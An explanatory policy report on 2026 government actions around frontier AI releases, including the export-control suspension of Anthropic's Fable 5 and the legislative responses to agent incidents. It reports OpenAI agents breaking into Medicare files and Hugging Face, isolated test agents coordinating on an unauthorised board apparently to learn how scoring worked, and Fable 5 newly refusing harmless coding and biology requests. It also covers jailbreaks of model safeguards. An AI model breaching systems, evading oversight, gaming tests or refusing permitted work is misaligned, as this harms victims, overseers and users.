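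OpenAI also submitted Astra to the government. CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review "productive" and told Axios that close engagement with the safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable. Altman had good reason to be polite about officials who might review his next model, so his praise is weak evidence that the review found anything useful.

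On 3 September, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, and ChatGPT's paying subscribers and outside software developers were due to get it over the following days, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Ordinary users would get a version with stricter safeguards.

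Nobody has published the dates of the government's review. A full 30-day review before 3 September would have started on 4 August, the day the White House was due to discuss the new framework with industry. Either OpenAI handed the model over almost at once, officials had less than the maximum 30 days, or they had already begun under an earlier arrangement such as CAISI's testing agreement. It is also unknown whether the NSA director formally designated Astra as a covered frontier model, or whether the first organisations to receive it were "trusted partners" as the order defines them.

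Other developers can conclude from Astra's release that a model rated Critical by its own maker may still reach the public within weeks if its most dangerous capabilities stay restricted. They can't tell which restrictions the government asked for and which OpenAI had already planned. The UK has disclosed more than the US, since AISI has published its own test results for Astra.

Since then, OpenAI's own rules have had a more visible effect on its releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were already out, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

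### Attempts to see the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

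The first batch of records arrived in mid-September, with almost all of its 132 pages redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had joined the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms of a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

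On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found in those categories, totalling 60 pages, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The index dates the framework to 31 July and cites three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The third fits a finished policy poorly, because courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they apply. The first would be enough by itself to withhold the framework if officials classified it properly.

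The framework therefore remained unpublished in early November, three months after officials finished it, and they have not announced any revision. In a follow-up article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so any such ban can't be absolute.

The institutions around the review have changed more than the public text has. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by 1 February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI's new name includes "superintelligence", but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office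 had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

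## What happened when the US government acted outside that review?

The US government intervened with AI developers three times in 2026 without using the voluntary review. In February, before the review existed, the Defense Department put Anthropic on a kind of blacklist. In June, while officials were still writing the review's rules, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. All three actions were discretionary, so neither company could have looked up in advance what would trigger them.

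### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded $200 million AI contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The later dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons was about a new contract the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to sign, as Herrera and Nolan explain in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The government was already using Anthropic's models in classified systems, as The Cairo Review notes, so the company may well have expected the Pentagon to compromise.

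The supply-chain designation that followed the failed talks barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors from using them on Pentagon contracts. No US business had received the designation before.

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, because the two were negotiating over them, but the severity of the response was a surprise. A supplier that refuses a customer's terms normally expects to lose the contract, but not its business with the customer's other suppliers.

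Anthropic sued and won an injunction in March, and conflicting rulings followed in August and September. Anyone forecasting the outcome would have had good reason to change their mind several times.

### What Anthropic expected from the Fable 5 launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. They pass these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which is meant for defenders, lacks the hacking safeguards.

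Anthropic had reason to think the government would accept the launch. In the preceding weeks, the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had notified officials of the launch several times and they had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim from Anthropic, that it had received explicit approval. Approval would make the government's reversal three days after the launch harder to explain than silence would.

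Anthropic had also warned in its launch post that ruling out universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, was probably impossible. Testers had not found one, although AISI had made some progress towards one in a short initial trial. The company therefore foresaw the kind of event that triggered the intervention, but it did not predict how officials would react to a much narrower jailbreak.

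### Warnings before the order

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that, before the launch, the NSA was already pressing the administration for emergency export controls. Its distrust had grown as Anthropic expanded access to the earlier Mythos Preview. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the company, denied any such links. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

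This was probably the best clue to which tool the government would choose. Officials were worried about which foreigners could use the model, and export controls are the obvious tool for that.

Other reports suggest that Anthropic had more direct warnings. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites an Axios report that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials did not object. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic this launch would be the first test case for the June order. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that people in the industry had been worrying for weeks about the government's changed attitude to AI.

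Most of these accounts appeared after the order and depend on unnamed sources, some of whom wanted to show that Anthropic should have known better. Published law and policy suggested that export controls were unlikely. In May 2025 the administration announced it was scrapping a Biden-era rule that put model weights under export control, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of US technology, which implies that many members thought existing law did not cover such use. A lawyer relying on published texts would have put the risk of an export order much lower than someone with a contact at the NSA would have.

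### From a phone call to a shutdown

The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards, and they told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on a call with White House officials about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials suggested he tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios.

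The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An administration official said colleagues had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was easy to reach.

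Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

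### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

David Sacks, an adviser to the president and formerly his AI "czar", gave the fullest public defence. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Digital Today reported that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials judged the evidence sufficient. IAPP reported that a senior official told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

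Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a fear that China could access or copy the model. But the administration's best argument comes from Anthropic's own decisions. The company had kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking skills, and Fable 5 was the same kind of model with safeguards added. If somebody could get past those safeguards within days, officials had reason to want the model offline while they found out how much it would reveal.

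Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had also got the model to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic then tested could do the same, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix a problem.

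Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying, that any gap in a model's safeguards justifies a recall. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so this standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

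Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the demonstrated jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Other security experts wrote in an open letter that competing models had the same weakness. But this evidence doesn't rule out that a cleverer version of the technique could have reached more dangerous abilities, and officials had known about the technique for only a day. That uncertainty could justify a short pause better than a suspension of nearly three weeks.

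Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune (2026), though the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as further proof that he had been right to throw the company out. An official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The request to OpenAI two weeks later gives this explanation some support, but OpenAI got much gentler treatment, so a grudge is still possible.

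### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known time the US has applied export controls to a particular frontier model. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving foreign nationals access and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

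He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation a new rule would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never written one this broad.

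Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for the order, which also covered users from outside those countries, such as a British bank or a Canadian programmer. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

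Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the model's weights, but it is a poor fit for a customer who sends a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover.

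The department's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology if foreign users can collect enough answers to train a copy, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't count sharing that version as a deemed export.

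Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it helps somebody build a cyber weapon. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's designation, which he calls dubious. But he thinks a ban on all foreign use would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

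Anthropic objected to the order publicly but complied within hours, without waiting for a court to rule. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Developers have to predict which powers officials might try to use, as well as which ones a court would uphold, because even an unlawful order can take a model offline for weeks.

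### How Anthropic got its models back

Both sides expected to resolve the dispute quickly. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem should be easy to resolve. Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Later that week, an Anthropic executive in Seoul said he was very confident that the models would be back within days. According to a US official quoted by Axios, CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its changes were not good enough and it would have to do more.

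Prediction markets were more cautious, giving a 57 per cent chance that the models would be back by 1 July, according to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), published on 20 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so a bet could have depended on whether "by" included that day. The price came a week after the order, so it doesn't show whether traders had expected the order.

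In a letter dated 26 June, the government first let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) gives the terms, based on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

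Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. Soon after the model returned, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

It is unclear how much all this improved safety. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards can hardly have been reckless. But that is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the official who spoke to Axios described CAISI as harder to satisfy than that suggests.

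The more useful result may be a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the scale's first criterion. If officials had used this scale in June and agreed with that score, they would have struggled to justify a recall. The scale would not bind the government, but both sides could use it to discuss the next jailbreak before anyone sets a 90-minute deadline.

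Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help them with testing, and computing power for their research. It had offered some of this before, and may have expected to do more under the June order anyway. But after the export controls, it could no longer treat its cooperation as entirely voluntary.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed the government its plans and the abilities of its GPT-5.6 models before launching them on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at about 20 members. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the concerns came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office.

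No public account identifies a legal power behind the request, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, having just seen the government shut off a competitor's best models. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it suggested names and the government gave feedback. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer. Both accounts could describe the same process, since a company in OpenAI's position would be unlikely to ignore negative feedback.

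According to TechSpot, the administration said it wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models. OpenAI objected that the restriction also kept the models from people defending their own systems, and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. It had also rated Sol's cyber risk below Critical. In its tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack on its own.

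OpenAI predicted that the models would be available to everybody in the coming weeks, and it released them to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. This forecast was better than Anthropic's, but it was also easier to make, because OpenAI was talking to officials every day about a launch that had not yet reached the public and had agreed to their request instead of disputing the reason for it.

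### Which of the three could a developer have predicted?

| | Supply-chain designation | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | GPT-5.6 Sol preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's expectation | Probably a compromise on contract terms | Launch would proceed; narrow jailbreaks would be routine | General release within weeks |
| Power used | Procurement and supply-chain authority | Export controls, through an "is informed" letter | None publicly identified; a request |
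| What set it off | Refusal to allow every lawful use | Amazon's jailbreak report, after distrust over foreign access | Concern about cyber abilities, after the Mythos and Fable dispute |
| How it ended | Appeals panel upheld it in September; rehearing requested | Controls lifted on 30 June, with conditions | General release on 9 July |
| Predictable from published rules? | No | The power was public, but its use on a hosted model was not foreseeable from the rules | No, but predictable from the June directive and officials' remarks |

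OpenAI could have predicted the request from what officials had said earlier in June. On 13 June, Axios published a remark that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's staff knew that result in advance, so any of them who had read the remark should have expected officials to take an interest. The company's safety framework was a poorer guide to how officials would respond, because a model rated below Critical was still restricted.

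Anthropic had no comparable precedent in June, and it mistakenly treated the government as if it had a single opinion. Some officials had tested Fable 5 and raised no objection that Anthropic acknowledges, while others at the NSA reportedly wanted to restrict it before its release. A company that asks only whether the government has tested its model could miss that disagreement. It would do better to ask which officials are still unhappy, what powers their departments have, and who else might call them. Anthropic should have considered that Amazon, an investor whose staff were testing Fable 5, might do so. The Cairo Review suggests that large cloud providers may come to act almost as regulators of the models they host.

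## Do incidents move governments more than capability thresholds do?

None of the three American interventions of February and June 2026 followed an accident, although many people who follow AI policy expect governments to wait for a visible failure before they act. Two incidents that summer are a better test of whether failures move governments. In both, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other people's computer systems. Australia then planned a law, while the White House settled for a voluntary accord with the companies.

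### What the agents did

In the first incident, in June, an OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data visited three Australian government websites. It also got into private files containing general data on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI did not notice until August. It told the government on 10 September by writing to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). About a week earlier, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The public learned of the breach in late September.

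The second incident was larger and came to light much faster. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. Woollacott reports that the agents reached the company's production database. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

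### How long governments took to respond

The table counts days from the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 16 July, except for Australia, where it counts from OpenAI's notice on 10 September.

| Response | Date | Days after disclosure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Week to 11 September | 51 to 57 | The Hugging Face attack |
| US: White House Accord | 29 September | 75 | Letting companies police themselves |
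| US: Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | 80 | Keeping America's lead and protecting Americans' interests |
| Australia: plan for mandatory duties and a regulator | 10 November | 61 | The Medicare incident |
| UK: Commons committee report | 18 November | 125 | Incidents that damaged trust, and gaps in the law |

The stated reasons support treating only some of the five responses as reactions to the incidents, although the dates fit all five. A sixth response probably wasn't prompted by the incidents, despite its timing. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

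### Australia changes its mind

The evidence that an incident changed government policy is strongest in Australia, because the government had recently decided the opposite. In December 2025 it dropped its promise of mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that it also set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers.

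Eleven months later, ministers announced that they would legislate after all. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
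- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the institute would supply technical expertise. Each duty reflects a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. The review recommended considering both mandatory reporting of misbehaving models within a fixed time and a criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

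Albanese called the direct effects of the breach "minor". He seems to have reacted at least as much to how his government found out, and to what a similar agent might do elsewhere. Both the plan and the review call for prompt notice, which fits that reading. A developer who predicted the response from the damage alone would have greatly underestimated it.

It is harder to say whether Australia would have legislated without the incident. The Hugging Face attack had already caused alarm. In October, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The incident probably explains the plan's timing and emphasis on reporting better than it explains the whole plan, which also covers risk management and published frameworks much like California's.

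The plan has no start date or draft text and does not bind anyone yet. Piper Alderman notes that ministers have not decided whether to define a frontier company by compute, capability, revenue or something else. So even a law prompted by an incident will need some threshold to determine who must obey it.

OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for the breach. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

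### The American accord

Hawley, a Republican, tied his inquiry to the Hugging Face attack. The White House gave other reasons for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

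Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The members answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and their 120-day report is due about 1 February 2027. Trump said the force would keep America leading the world in the technology and protect all Americans' interests.

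The accord also came 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed with him. Trump may have been responding to them as much as to the attack. He had dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as a "hoax", according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*, so the incidents do not seem to have changed his mind about the danger, and at most made it awkward for him to do nothing.

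### Britain's committees and its prime minister

British ministers were talking about legislation within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. In early August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could introduce binding rules if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. A committee chair then asked him, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what the attack meant for Britain's safety framework and whether its reporting requirements were adequate. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told Woollacott that the promise came with no new power, timetable or obligation on developers.

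Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called on 14 September for an AI bill and a regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), cites the July attack, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. But the report's summary is mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress, so the attack probably added one more example to a case the committee would have made anyway.

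The incidents matter more in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It argues that Britain will not adopt AI widely unless people trust it, and that agents have damaged that trust by breaking out of tests and getting into government systems. It identifies ten gaps in the law, including that officials have no statutory right to examine a model or power to stop its release.

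The House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that a regulator separate from AISI could pause risky training, prohibit a deployment or suspend a service. The committee can only recommend this. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a reply would be due by about 18 January 2027.

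The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both an attack and a warning to get the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI. The attack, on 26 November, hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and led officials to take online welfare and pension services down. On 29 November, AISI wrote to warn Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it stressed that it was highly uncertain.

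In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham links the prospect of AI improving itself to his call for an international agreement, to be negotiated while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He cites the attack when ordering an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. His stated reasons suggest, at least roughly, that the capability warning led to diplomacy and the attack led to domestic security measures. The release mentions a cyber security bill already before Parliament, but not the frontier AI bill that the committee wanted.

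Burnham also acted before anyone had explained what AI contributed to the attack. He first told MPs that the attack's speed indicated the use of AI tools, then said he was confirming their use. He did not describe the attack or say whether AI had helped human hackers or acted alone (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Other government statements that day were more cautious.

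### Why one country planned a law and another signed an accord

Jurisdiction explains part of the difference. OpenAI's agent had entered an Australian government system from abroad, and Australian ministers had no established way to question the company or inspect the model. Control over market access gives them some power, because the proposed duties would apply to any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Washington can already put pressure on developers, as it did with Anthropic in June, so the president can get much of what he wants from a company without a new statute.

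Britain is in a weaker position than either. It depends on American models, and a committee of MPs warned in July that the country might not be able to count on them, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). Britain also has better early access to those models than any other foreign government, but only because companies agree to it. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. That could persuade a minister to make access compulsory, or to avoid annoying the companies.

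Industrial interests also matter, though they are not decisive. A strict American law would mostly restrain American companies, which are among the country's most valuable. Australia has no comparable developer to protect. It does want data centres, and OpenAI is helping to build a very large one outside Sydney, but ministers still proposed penalties. They may have judged that OpenAI would stay anyway, as the EU did when Altman threatened to leave in 2023.

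Rivalry with China matters more to the US government than to the Australian or British governments. Trump worries that any slowdown would give Chinese companies an advantage. Neither Australia nor Britain has a lead over China in frontier models, so they have less to lose by slowing down.

The difference is that Albanese leads a government that wants to legislate, whereas the American president opposes binding rules and can veto them. Public opinion is a poor explanation, because although Albanese had voters in mind when he said that "social licence" was critical, Americans seem to want rules too. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, cites polling in which four in five Americans would keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. The figure was almost as high among Republicans.

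### The November elections and the veto

On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) puts their lead in the national House vote at 14 percentage points. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the result to anger over prices and the Iran war and concern about corruption. Wiblin thinks AI may have been the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash. That is plausible but hard to verify, and even if he is right, it is too little to call the result a mandate to regulate AI.

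Several bipartisan AI bills are before Congress, and Tam lists incident reporting among the duties they would create. Anthropic has also been circulating its own draft. Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

From then on, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, but senators can block most bills by filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to overcome. Even if all 56 Democrats supported an AI bill, they would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks they could probably get them, since Republicans such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pressed for action on AI.

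A veto is a much bigger obstacle. Congress can override one only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. The numbers of Republicans needed are

67 − 56 = 11 in the Senate and 290 − 259 = 31 in the House.

The bill needs a quarter of the 44 Republican senators but only about 18 per cent of House Republicans, so the Senate is the harder chamber. For each Democrat who votes against the bill, one more Republican must vote for it.

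Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. The veto threat was probably more a signal than a plan, but given his record on AI rules, a developer would be unwise to expect him to sign a strict bill.

Congress could get round a veto by attaching AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject. Wiblin thinks some narrower measures might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft, and possibly incident reporting to Congress and protection for whistleblowers. Committees can also call company staff to testify under oath without the president's approval. Such hearings may be the election's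 most predictable effect on developers, and the Hugging Face attack is an obvious subject for them.

Wiblin claims that nothing did more to build support in Congress than the attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September that AI could kill everyone. He offers no evidence for this, and a resignation is neither an incident nor a capability threshold. He guesses that winning over Trump or a veto-proof majority would take another shock at least as great.

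### Governments that acted before an accident

Several governments acted in 2026 because of what models could do, before they knew of any accident. On 25 May, Britain and Australia announced a pact on AI security risks. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) cited AISI's findings on how quickly models were getting better at complex cyber attacks to explain the pact's urgency. Australia's Home Affairs department sent its agencies a security advisory about frontier AI, which it called an "anticipated step change in capability". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* named Anthropic's Mythos as an example.

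The joint warning from five countries' cyber agencies on 22 June is especially useful evidence because neither the Medicare breach nor the attack on Hugging Face can have prompted it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) explains that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. The Medicare breach may already have happened, but even OpenAI didn't know about it at the time, and the attack on Hugging Face came three weeks later.

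In the United States, the June executive order followed the announcement of Mythos, and the export controls on Fable 5 followed a jailbreak. Those controls were harsher than anything the government did after the Hugging Face attack, when it left OpenAI's existing models on the market.

Most of these measures came from security officials, who can see test results and intelligence that legislators usually can't. The officials could issue a warning or use an existing power within days. Legislators generally need a reason they can explain to the public, and a breached government website is easier to explain than a score on a hacking test.

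Even so, legislators have passed laws without waiting for an accident. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025 out of concern about possible catastrophes. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, five days before the Hugging Face attack began. Some incidents also don't lead to laws. By early August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations, but no government is known to have proposed a law specifically in response. Australia's case was unusual because the victim was the government and the company took weeks to tell it.

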